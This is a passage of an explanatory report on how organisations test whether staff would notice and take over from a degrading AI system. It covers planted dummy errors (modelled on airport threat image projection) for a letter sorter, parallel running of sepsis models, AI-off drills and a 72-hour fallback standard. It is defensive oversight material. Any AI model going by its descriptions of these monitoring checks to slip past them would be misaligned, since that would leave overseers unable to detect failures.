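Airports have long used planted errors to test screeners' vigilance. The idea is older than airport screening, and in *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark about people who monitored radar or inspected industrial goods. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software reveals that the item was false. The screener then checks the bag again without it, so a false item can't distract from a real one for long.

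The largest analysis, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers four years at one European airport, with 728 screeners and 1,199,838 false items. The software added a false item to 2.9 per cent of bags. On average, screeners found somewhat less than 90 per cent of these items in the first two and a half years, and the rate rose over time. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, the airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79 per cent of those items. Screeners who were better at finding false items were also better at finding real ones, so the false items are useful for comparing screeners, but they make detection look better than it is.

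One reason is that some of the false items look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied images from an airport where screeners missed 11.7 per cent of false threats. In roughly one image in six, the item looked out of place, for example because everything else in the tray lay at a different angle. They estimate that without such items, the miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent. The effect is small, so fake-looking images can't explain most of the gap between false and real items.

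Planted errors also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and airports show screeners false threats partly to keep them alert. A centre that plants errors in its sorter's output might therefore make its clerks more vigilant while the planting continues. This is a benefit, but the results may not apply after the centre stops.

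Assessing individual screeners takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false items per person were enough for rough comparisons as long as detection stayed below 90 per cent. If the result could send someone to remedial training, they recommend a stricter standard, which took 214 items on average. They could not measure false alarms, because the airport's system counted all rejected bags together, including those with too much liquid. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study in which detection started to fall after ten minutes of screening under a high workload, so a trial should spread its planted errors over the whole shift.

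### A trial for the letter sorter

The trial below is hypothetical. It adapts the airports' method by planting invented letters, so every real letter keeps the label the sorter gave it. The sorter handles 1,000 letters a day and normally misdirects 5 per cent of them.

An engineer first writes 660 dummy letters, based on old ones but with new names, addresses and dates. Most are about two or three subjects, because a real decline tends to affect some kinds of letter more than others. Two retired clerks then try to pick out 50 of the dummies mixed with 50 real letters, and the engineer rewrites any they recognise.

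On the first day, software adds 12 dummies to the queue, each labelled for the wrong team. The daily number rises by 12, reaching 120 on the tenth day. The error rate that staff see therefore rises by about one percentage point a day, from 5 to 15 per cent.

When someone forwards a dummy, the software records the catch and withdraws the letter. At the end of the day, it withdraws the remaining dummies and records them as missed. If a member of staff answers a dummy, the software intercepts the reply. The dummies take up to four hours of clerks' time a day, so the centre adds a clerk to the rota. It does this for the whole quarter so that the rota doesn't reveal the date of the trial. An observer follows the real letters and stops the trial if any of them waits a day longer than usual, if the sorter's real error rate seems to have passed 8 per cent, or if the centre has an emergency.

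The city's head of customer services approves the trial. Only she, the engineer and the observer know the date, which they draw at random from a twelve-week period. Everyone else, including the operations manager, knows that a trial will take place during those weeks. Managers and staff representatives agree in advance that the report will not name individuals.

As soon as someone declares the sorter degraded, the software stops adding dummies and the observer reveals the trial. The clerks then sort by hand for two days, as an announced AI-off drill. If nobody has declared the sorter degraded by the end of day ten, the trial ends.

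| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Someone records a concern, or reports that a chart has passed its limit, by the end of day six |
| Time to declare | Within one working day of that report, and by the end of day eight at the latest |
| Time to stable manual control | Clerks are sorting letters as fast as they arrive within four hours of the declaration |
| Error rate under fallback | No more than ten errors in a sample of 200 letters sorted by hand |
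| Backlog under fallback | Fewer than 200 letters waiting after two days |
| False declarations | No more than one in the rest of the twelve weeks |

The deadline is day eight because the tolerance suggested earlier was 500 misdirected letters beyond the normal number. The software will have planted 432 dummies by the end of day eight and 540 by the end of day nine.

The centre can calculate beforehand whether its charts are likely to meet this deadline. If errors are independent, a rule that triggers after more than ten errors in a sample of 100 on two consecutive days would meet it in only about three out of four trials. A CUSUM chart with 200 labelled letters a day would trigger on about day five. A centre that keeps the simpler rule therefore depends on its clerks to report the problem in the remaining trials.

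The trial also measures the share of errors that staff catch, which the earlier calculations assumed to be 80 per cent. With 432 dummies, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Divided among 20 clerks, that is only about 22 each, far too few to judge any one clerk by the airport's standard.

A failed trial is more informative than a passed one. A centre with only a 50% chance of catching a decline in time would still pass three trials in a row one time in eight. Staff who know that a trial is coming are likely to be more alert than usual, and the dummies contain only the kinds of error that the engineer thought of.

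### Running two systems side by side

An organisation can test a replacement without relying on it by running both systems on the same cases and acting on the output of only one. Four US health systems ran both versions of the Epic Sepsis Model after switching to the second. Staff saw alerts from the new version, while the old one kept calculating scores in the background. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital encounters at these health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

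The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across health systems, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the alert level was set so that each version caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one. If the new version later degraded, a hospital would know roughly what it would lose by going back to the old one, without having exposed any patient to the old version's alerts to find out.

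The comparison may slightly favour the new version. The study counted an infection as suspected when staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Patients flagged by the new version may therefore have been more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. The effect is probably limited, since sepsis rates at all four health systems stayed in line with earlier years.

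Parallel running is less useful for a manual fallback. The service centre can measure how accurately clerks work at an unhurried pace by having them sort a sample of letters without seeing the sorter's labels. It still wouldn't know how the clerks would cope with a full day's post.

### Drills without AI

No hospital, bank or industrial plant appears to have published the results of an AI-off drill in 2025 or 2026. The law does little to encourage such drills. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), existing rules on emergency operations and recovery don't require organisations to be able to deliver a service without AI. Shelby wants firms to test their fallbacks by using them, and to treat any fallback that exists only on paper as a finding of the highest importance.

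Hospitals practise for failures of their ordinary computer systems. California Hospital Association's *Ready When the Lights Go Out* (2025) describes one hospital's programme, which included frontline drills and command-centre discussion exercises. The hospital learned early on that its plan for losing one system often depended on another system still working. Suncoast Health simulated a 48-hour downtime to prepare for a cyberattack, according to DHI, a digital health publisher. ECRI's *When healthcare systems go dark* recommends that exercises include long outages and partial failures instead of idealised recoveries. Partial failures are the closest of these scenarios to degradation, because staff have to work out which information they can still trust.

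Real outages can serve as unplanned tests of fallback procedures. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of two to three hours in early September 2026. An organisation whose fallback was another company's model could have found both its main model and its fallback unavailable. Anyone who recorded the backlog and error rate that day has some of the data a drill would have produced.

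Staff may undermine a drill by using a different AI tool. The security firm CultureAI found that one in eleven users of Microsoft's Copilot switched to another AI tool during an outage, according to ITPro's *Looking for workarounds*. Of those who switched, 40 per cent used free accounts or tools that needed no account, and a third of that group entered personal or sensitive business data. A clerk who pasted letters into a free chatbot during the service centre's drill would make the manual fallback look faster than it is and expose residents' private details. The centre should tell staff which tools count as AI and check that nobody uses them during the drill.

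### The 72-hour proposal

A 2026 proposal would turn the AI-off drill into a standard. Institutions would have to show that they could operate without AI for 72 hours, under stress and within agreed error limits. They would report how long staff took to reach safe manual control, how many errors staff made, and what share had taken part in a drill. A chemical plant, for example, might aim to bring a unit under stable manual control within 30 minutes.

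The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical discussion exercise about the distillation column mentioned earlier, which contains no data from a real plant. In the exercise, an AI system has adjusted the column's settings and filtered its alarms for three years. It starts to recommend more aggressive operation, the column's readings swing back and forth, and alarms contradict each other. The operators declare an emergency and switch the AI system off, while the independent safety shutdown stays ready.

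In the story, the operators lose the display that summarised their safety margins, and the list of alarms becomes harder to read. Newer staff aren't sure what the normal manual settings are, and one junior operator has only learned about running the column without the AI system from training slides. The group first expects to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, then concludes that it could take considerably longer. These are plausible problems for a plant to look for, but only a drill on a simulator or a real unit could establish how long stabilising the column would take.

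Three days is a sensible length for a drill because it includes night shifts, several crew changes and fatigue that a two-hour exercise misses. It is arbitrary as a universal standard, because an office can look fine after three days while its backlog is growing out of control. The standard also covers only what happens once the AI system is off, so a plant could meet it even if its staff were slow to notice bad advice from the system.

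### What drills cost and what they preserve

A one-day drill costs the service centre £4,600 on the earlier figures, the same as a one-day false declaration. The benefit depends on how much skill the drill preserves. If the sorter misdirects 15 per cent of letters for 20 days, switching to the practised clerks in the earlier example saves £24,000 after switching costs, while switching to the unpractised ones saves nothing. One drill a year would therefore pay for itself if such a decline happened at least once every five years. This assumes that a single day is enough to keep the clerks in practice, which nobody has measured.

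Clerks can get some practice with almost no extra work. The centre already needs people to label a random sample of letters to monitor the sorter. If the clerks take turns doing this and can't see the sorter's labels, it keeps them in practice, though it doesn't test the switch to manual sorting or whether they can keep up the pace for a full day.

Repeated tests would reveal whether the practice is sufficient. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) suggests switching the AI off at intervals and calculating the change in unaided performance:

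rate of change = (later performance − earlier performance) / time between tests

If clerks sort 97 per cent of letters correctly in January and 94 per cent in July, their accuracy is falling by an average of half a percentage point a month. The paper used this method only in a simulation, and a real office would need enough letters in each test to distinguish a loss of skill from chance variation.

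Managers have the least reason to fund practice when the AI system works well. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that a better automated checker can leave people less able to take over, because extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working. A manager who looks only at normal days will therefore see drills as a waste, and the loss of skill will become apparent only when the checker is unavailable or the work goes beyond what it can handle.

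A drill may also harm the people a service is meant to help. At the benefits office, a day without AI could leave hundreds of claims undecided, and some claimants need the money that week. In a hospital, slower work could injure someone. The University of York guidance suggests training staff through simulation outside the care environment and dry runs inside it, and TV Tech advises never interrupting a live transmission for an exercise. The benefits office could limit the harm by having three trained staff decide one claim in ten by hand for a day. That would show how fast and how accurately they work, but not whether the office could find the other 23 people it would need without AI.
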